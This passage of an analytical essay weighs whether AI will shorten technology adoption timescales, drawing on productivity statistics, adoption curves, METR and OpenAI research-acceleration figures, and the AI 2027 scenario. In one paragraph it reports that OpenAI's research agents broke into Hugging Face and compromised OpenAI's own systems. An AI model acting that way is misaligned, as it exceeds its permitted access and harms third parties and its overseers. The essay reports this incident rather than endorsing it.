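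Productivity growth of 2.1% is close to the American average since 1947 and better than in the 2010s, but AI is probably not the main reason for the improvement. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, and puts average growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. Productivity has therefore grown more slowly in the past year, when AI use was highest, than it did on average before. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. Some of that investment is presumably in data centres, but this reflects the building of AI rather than its productive use.

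AI could have had a useful effect that these figures don't show. If workers use it for 5.7% of their hours and get a third more done in those hours, total output rises by about 1.9%. Spread over three years, that is 0.6 percentage points a year, which is hard to see in figures that can swing by two points between quarters. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise the efficiency with which the economy uses labour and capital together by less than 0.07 points a year over ten years, which is too little for national statistics to detect.

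### The productivity J-curve

There is another reason why productivity may not rise at first. In a 2021 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a general-purpose technology requires investments that accountants mostly fail to record, such as training staff and redesigning work. The firm's statistics include the hours that employees spend on this, but not the value of what they create. Measured productivity is

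measured output / hours,

while a fuller measure would be

(measured output + value of the unrecorded investment) / hours.

Measured productivity is too low while firms are investing heavily, because the statistics leave out assets the firms are building. It rises quickly later, when firms benefit from those assets, so its graph looks like a J.

Imagine a firm with 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of services a year. AI makes them 5% more productive, but five of them spend the year reorganising the firm around it. The other 95 produce

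95 × $105,000 = $9.975 million,

almost exactly the $10 million the firm produced before. An economist would find no effect, although AI is already helping and the firm has built something valuable. If the reorganisation then makes all 100 employees 20% more productive than they were originally, output jumps to $12 million. The factory owners who waited decades to benefit from electric motors went through a much longer version of this.

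Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark shows the signs of such a trough, because adoption is widespread and employers are investing in training and oversight, but there is no measurable gain yet. The software company studied by He and colleagues also fits this pattern. Its monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while it also had to rebuild its review process.

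A technology's supporters can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result by saying that the gains are coming. But a technology that will never be worth much also produces null results in its early years. Evidence of investment helps only a little, since firms also invest in technologies that fail. A better test is whether firms that reorganised early pull ahead of similar firms over the following years.

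The theory also explains less about the Danish results than it seems to, because it concerns productivity, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard measured earnings and hours. Workers could become much more productive without earning more if their employers keep the gains as profit or pass them on to customers as lower prices. Finding no effect on pay is therefore weak evidence about whether productivity changed.

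### First use, reorganised firms and the whole economy

Brooks is wrong about how long first use takes. Chatbots took about three years to reach half of working-age Americans and less than four to reach more than a billion people a week. Brooks might count from a later date because ChatGPT was not yet a solidly engineered product in 2022, but that would make the measured adoption time even shorter.

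Adoption by firms is harder to judge. If the share of firms using AI rose from 18% around December 2025 to 21% in May 2026, a logistic curve through those points has a k of about 0.45. Adoption would then pass 50% in 2029 and reach 90% in early 2034, eleven years after ChatGPT's release. But the survey's estimates varied by at least three points during those same months, so the true growth rate could be quite different. With half that k, adoption would not reach 90% until late 2041, nineteen years after the release and almost exactly on Brooks's schedule. Another two or three years of data should be enough to distinguish these two paths.

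Even on the faster path, firms would not necessarily have reorganised, because a firm counts as a user if one employee drafted one advertisement with AI. No national survey yet measures how many firms have rebuilt their work around AI. The shallow use of AI across tasks suggests that few have, and the studies of programmers suggest that the gains will be limited until they do. This reorganisation could quite plausibly take twenty years, but new firms can design their work around AI from the start, and competition from them could force older firms to move sooner.

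The economy has not changed enough to be evidence against Brooks's fifty-year figure. Fewer young people are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment has grown and productivity growth is ordinary. This doesn't confirm his figure either, because four years of data would look much the same whether the large effects arrive in ten years or sixty. If AI added one percentage point to annual productivity growth for a decade, output per hour would end up about 10% higher than otherwise. An effect that large by the late 2030s would be strong evidence that fifty years is too long.

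## Whether AI will shorten the time scales

A reader commenting on Brooks's August essay asked whether technology cycles were getting shorter. Cars took fifty years to become commonplace, the reader wrote, but a technology in the age of generative AI might take perhaps ten. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. He compared the reader to believers who expect to be alive when Jesus returns, and wrote that the only reason to think this time was different was a wish to be among the chosen.

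The wish may be real, but it doesn't make the claim false. Past failures do make it less likely. Suppose people had said "this time is different" about twenty technologies and been right about one. The next such claim would start with odds of 1 to 19. If somebody then found evidence ten times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds would become

(1/19) × 10 = 10/19,

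which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34%. So a poor record calls for strong evidence, but evidence about how a particular technology works can outweigh it. Brooks allows for exceptions too. In November, he wrote that a hyped technology sometimes does change the world forever, though rarely.

People can use AI, unlike steam engines or containers, for some of the work of inventing and installing technology, including better AI. There is now good evidence that this speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that it speeds up adoption or manufacturing, which account for most of the years in Brooks's scheme.

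### How AI could speed up each stage

AI could shorten research by helping to build better AI. Agents write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so an AI company finds improvements sooner. The company builds those improvements into its next model, which is then better at research. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement, especially when AI does nearly all the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the progress so far at the company, which develops Claude. Its staff wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents that can write and edit whole files.

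Such a loop is easiest to start in AI research because the experiments run on computers. In other fields, an experiment takes as long as a patient takes to recover or a battery takes to wear out. Testing took up most of the nine years that new cancer treatments needed to reach German guidelines, and producing ideas faster would not have shortened the testing.

AI agents could also shorten deployment by doing the integration work. A firm that buys a new program has to connect it to its existing records, rewrite its procedures, train its staff and deal with cases the supplier didn't think of. An agent could read the old code, write the connections, test them and answer the staff's questions. This has happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where several teams have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting,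 and one team has ended its sessions.

OpenAI is about the most favourable setting possible, since its systems are modern and its staff built the agents. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output much less in old code than in new. Another reader of Brooks's essay still regarded LLMs in important business processes as a liability, and a firm that shares this view is unlikely to let an LLM rebuild its accounts system.

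Much of the delay also comes from people outside the firm. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, legal compliance, old systems, cultural adjustment and political opposition, and argues that people dismiss these obstacles too easily by appealing to competitive pressure. An agent may draft an application to a regulator in an hour, but the regulator will still take months to decide. Agents could shorten this delay only if regulators and courts used them too, and those institutions are slow partly because people want a chance to object.

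For hardware, AI could design parts, simulate them and write the software that controls them, which would reduce the number of prototypes a company has to build, but the company would still have to get the product made. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It already had working designs for both the chips and the factory, so faster design would have saved it little time. Robots could eventually speed up construction, but only once there are plenty of them with good enough hands, and building those robots is itself a slow hardware project.

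### What OpenAI's research agents can do

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI doing research, all about its own staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a human researcher worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. These figures measure running time, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.

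The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has a better measure. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models.

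Because success rates cannot exceed 100%, it makes sense to extrapolate the odds of success, as on a logistic curve. The odds rose from 0.30 (23/77) to 0.85 (46/54) in seven months. At the same pace, agents would reach a 90% success rate, or odds of 9, after another sixteen months, in early 2028. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher is at least consistent with this trend.

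But a system that completes 90% of short tasks is not yet a researcher. A project that needs ten such tasks in a row, with nobody correcting the failures, would succeed only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of the time. At October's 46%, the figure would be about 0.04%. Agents can check their work and try again, so they should do better than this, but the calculation helps to explain why people still have to step in so often. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the first part of 2026 needed at least one human intervention.

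People also decide what to work on. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, high-level planning was still a minimal share. The company expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, though computing power may be another. It doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures suggest.

The agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 by the November report, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, but ordinary firms do not, so agents could transform research at AI companies well before most other firms can afford to use them the same way.

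OpenAI has also had to slow down for safety reasons. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and compromised OpenAI's own research systems. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted experiments with its Astra models because they might be dangerously good at hacking, and the computing power used for those experiments fell by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of that fall, so the restriction redirected research much more than it reduced it.

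### Whether the models are improving faster

A company could complete more research tasks without making better models any sooner, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at the models themselves. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on internal test results, data on staff and computing power, employee surveys and interviews with about fifteen employees. The main measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about twice as fast as before.

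The estimated acceleration is much less precise than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

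METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other causes mattered more when it began in late 2025. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger suggests that one such cause may have been a one-off benefit from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's progress on the ECI doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models. Nobody credited agents with that speedup, since they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later.

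Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this argument. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability when reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The second half should become easier to judge within a year. Anthropic's progress should settle at about twice its old speed if the company received a one-off benefit. If its own models are causing the acceleration, progress should keep speeding up as they improve, unless something else holds it back.

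If AI really has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why. A model's capability depends on training compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training it, and on "compute multipliers", the discoveries that get more out of each calculation. If compute grows at rate c and the multipliers grow at rate m, total progress is c + m. To double the total while c stays the same, the multipliers must grow at a new rate m′, where

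c + m′ = 2(c + m), so m′/m = 2 + c/m.

If c is between m/2 and m, the multipliers have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour L and experiment compute E matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × E). If E is fixed, L has to grow by the square of the speed-up in discovery. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

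Those self-reports could easily be too high, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a more cautious estimate from July, listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what individual researchers could do. Anthropic had by then reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI.

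Cotra's estimate depends heavily on how well extra labour can make up for limited compute. In the simple version of Demirer and colleagues' model of software development, even unlimited AI-written code raised finished output by only 26%, because it substituted so poorly for human effort. If labour substituted as poorly for compute in AI research, no amount of help from agents could have doubled progress. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that METR's finding rules out such strong bottlenecks, though he thinks a compute shortage could still slow research later.

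Even on Cotra's estimate, though, making labour ten times as fast only doubles the rate of progress. Much of the gain in researchers' speed is lost while the model is being developed, before anyone outside the company has tried to use it.

### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show a larger acceleration, but in a narrower measure. In pretraining, the first stage of an LLM's education, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of

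−ln p,

where p is the probability that it gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the loss of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

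A model's loss can fall seven times as fast without the model becoming useful seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. METR has also noticed that broader capability indexes stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss departed from its trend. Its researchers hypothesize that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

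The sudden fall may also have little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, with plenty of spare computing power available to apply it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from that period as the product of two years of research.

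A rough calculation suggests that this could explain a good part of the fall. Eight months at the new rate and the two preceding years at the old one lower the loss by

(8/12 × 0.156) + (2 × 0.022) ≈ 0.15,

or about 0.055 a year over the whole period. That is two and a half times the old rate instead of seven. Even this may be too high as a measure of acceleration, because the old rate includes the two years in which OpenAI was stuck.

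### Tweaks, theorems and new ideas

None of these measures counts new technologies. Brooks distinguishes the slow work of forming an idea from the gold rush of tweaks that follows, and most of the evidence so far is about the tweaks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more direct test, in which AI agents tried to beat the record in a speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but their successors GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle go into the project, and praised one of them, but called most of the rest parameter tweaking.

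Stronger models have since replaced all four. A contest that people have worked on for a long time may also have few big ideas left. Still, an AI that speeds up tweaks would shorten the part of research that was already fast.

Mathematics provides better evidence that AI can do more than this. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

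Brooks says that some research takes far longer than twenty years because of one very hard step. This problem is one of the best-known examples, and a mathematician working with AI solved it. Forecasters can therefore no longer assume that a problem experts have failed to solve for decades will take decades more.

A theorem is unusual, though, because it is finished once somebody has proved and checked it. Lean could check the Riemann proof without anyone building anything. To test a new battery, an engineer has to make one, charge it hundreds of times, and then find out whether a factory can produce a million at a reasonable price.

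Better reasoning would have shortened some delays in the history of neural networks much more than others. Part of the mathematics for training hidden units existed sixteen years before researchers showed that it worked. An AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might well have closed that gap in months. But LeCun's networks of 1989 mostly needed faster computers and more photographs, and better reasoning would have helped much less. Whether AI shortens the research on a particular technology therefore depends on the cause of the delay, which is often hard to identify beforehand.

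### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Two rival forecasts appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. One was *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Like Brooks, they separate invention from adoption, and they argue that progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications and the adoption of those applications each have their own speed. They published this more than a year before his August essay, and gave far more evidence.

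*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. In it, AI automates programming in early 2027, then AI research, and becomes far more intelligent than people by the end of the year. It then designs robots and directs the building of factories in special economic zones, where governments have relaxed the usual rules. The scenario's answer to Brooks is that sufficiently intelligent AI would also solve the problems of supply chains and construction, and that governments afraid of falling behind their rivals would not hold it back.

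The two sides disagree less about AI research than about its consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor think success in the laboratory does not remove the obstacles outside it, because firms and institutions still have to change. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think enough intelligence, working fast enough, can overcome most of those obstacles in a year or two. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. They also warned that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood the argument. The argument never depended on slow AI progress, so the rapid progress of 2026 counts against it less than one might think.

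Narayanan has since given more prominence to a condition on the framework. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called it correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he denies that any milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he still presented past technologies as a guide to AI, according to the description of his interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

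The condition is sensible, but it makes the framework less informative about the case that people worry about most. METR published its assessment of Anthropic four months after the keynote. If the acceleration at Anthropic is real and continues, Narayanan will need to say how much self-improvement counts as a discontinuity.

The *AI 2027* team has changed its dates more often. In late 2025 it published a new model in which programming is automated a few years later than in the scenario, partly because the team expected less help from AI along the way. In the spring of 2026 the team moved its estimates earlier again. In Kwa's simplified version of the team's model, from February, AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032.

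Events have so far moved closer to the original scenario, which had AI speeding up the search for better algorithms by 50% in early 2026 and threefold in January 2027. Cotra puts the growth of compute multipliers at Anthropic in October 2026 at 2 to 3 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the real world several months ahead of the scenario. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, sooner than the *AI 2027* team has projected.

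In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. It says that, by its own measurements, it met the first goal on time, and it still expects to meet the second on schedule. So far this forecast has held up better than the car makers' promises Brooks collected, though he is often right to mock forecasts from companies that are raising money.

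An automated researcher would not necessarily lead to superintelligence. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models must supply more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort despite limited compute, and that effort must produce better models. If any step is too weak, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the loop fades out. METR's findings made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also expects a year or more of rapid progress and considers self-improvement real, but argues that friction will prevent runaway improvement.

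Companies might also choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each AI company commit to limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that it won't cross until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is willing to work on shared measures, though he thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit. If such commitments held, the speed of AI research would depend partly on safety work, which nobody knows how to schedule either.

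### How much faster research would help

If research takes 15 years, deployment 20 and economic change 50, and each begins when the last one ends, a technology needs 85 years to go from an idea to a changed economy. Let r, d and e be the factors by which AI speeds up research, deployment and economic change. The total is then

T = 15/r + 20/d + 50/e.

If research becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, T falls only to 1.5 + 20 + 50 = 71.5 years. Speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

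| Research | Deployment | Economic change | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | Same speed | Same speed | 85 |
| 10 times faster | Same speed | Same speed | 71.5 |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | Same speed | 61.5 |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | Same speed | 53.5 |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 2 times faster | 36.5 |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 8.5 |

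Even instant research would save only 15 years, while doubling the speed of the two later stages would save 35. The reader who suggested a ten-year cycle in effect proposed something near the last row. Brooks's reply amounts to defending the first row, or perhaps the second. *AI 2027* goes beyond the last row. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept that research could speed up a lot, but doubt that the other stages could speed up nearly as much.

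The histories of electricity and containers suggest that deployment and economic change overlap. If the 50 years start when the product goes on sale and include the 20 years of deployment, the total is 65 years before any speedup. Research that is ten times faster cuts it to 51.5 years. If deployment also becomes ten times faster and the 30 years after it stay the same, the total is 1.5 + 2 + 30 = 33.5 years. Faster deployment removes a larger share of the total here than in the table.

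Fifteen years is also too short for some research. Neural networks took about 80 years to get from McCulloch and Pitts to ChatGPT. If research took 80 years and the stages didn't overlap, the total would be 150 years, and making the research ten times faster would cut it to 78. AI could therefore make the most difference to ideas that have been stuck for a long time, if they are stuck for lack of insight rather than equipment.

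The research that led to LLM products is already done, so it can no longer be sped up. Further research matters only if it makes LLMs easier to adopt. It often will, because a model that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking and fits into existing work with less reorganisation. But rapid progress can also delay adoption. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers may put off a purchase when they expect a better version soon. A firm that has just rebuilt its procedures around one model may also regret it when the next one comes out six months later.

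The survey data on American firms allow a rough estimate of d. On the faster of the two paths that fit the data, 90% of firms would be using AI eleven years after ChatGPT's release, rather than the twenty or more Brooks expects, so d would be a little under 2. On the slower path, d would be about 1. AI agents may not have caused any speedup, since chatbots were easy to adopt from the beginning. There is no comparable estimate for e, which affects the longest of the three periods.
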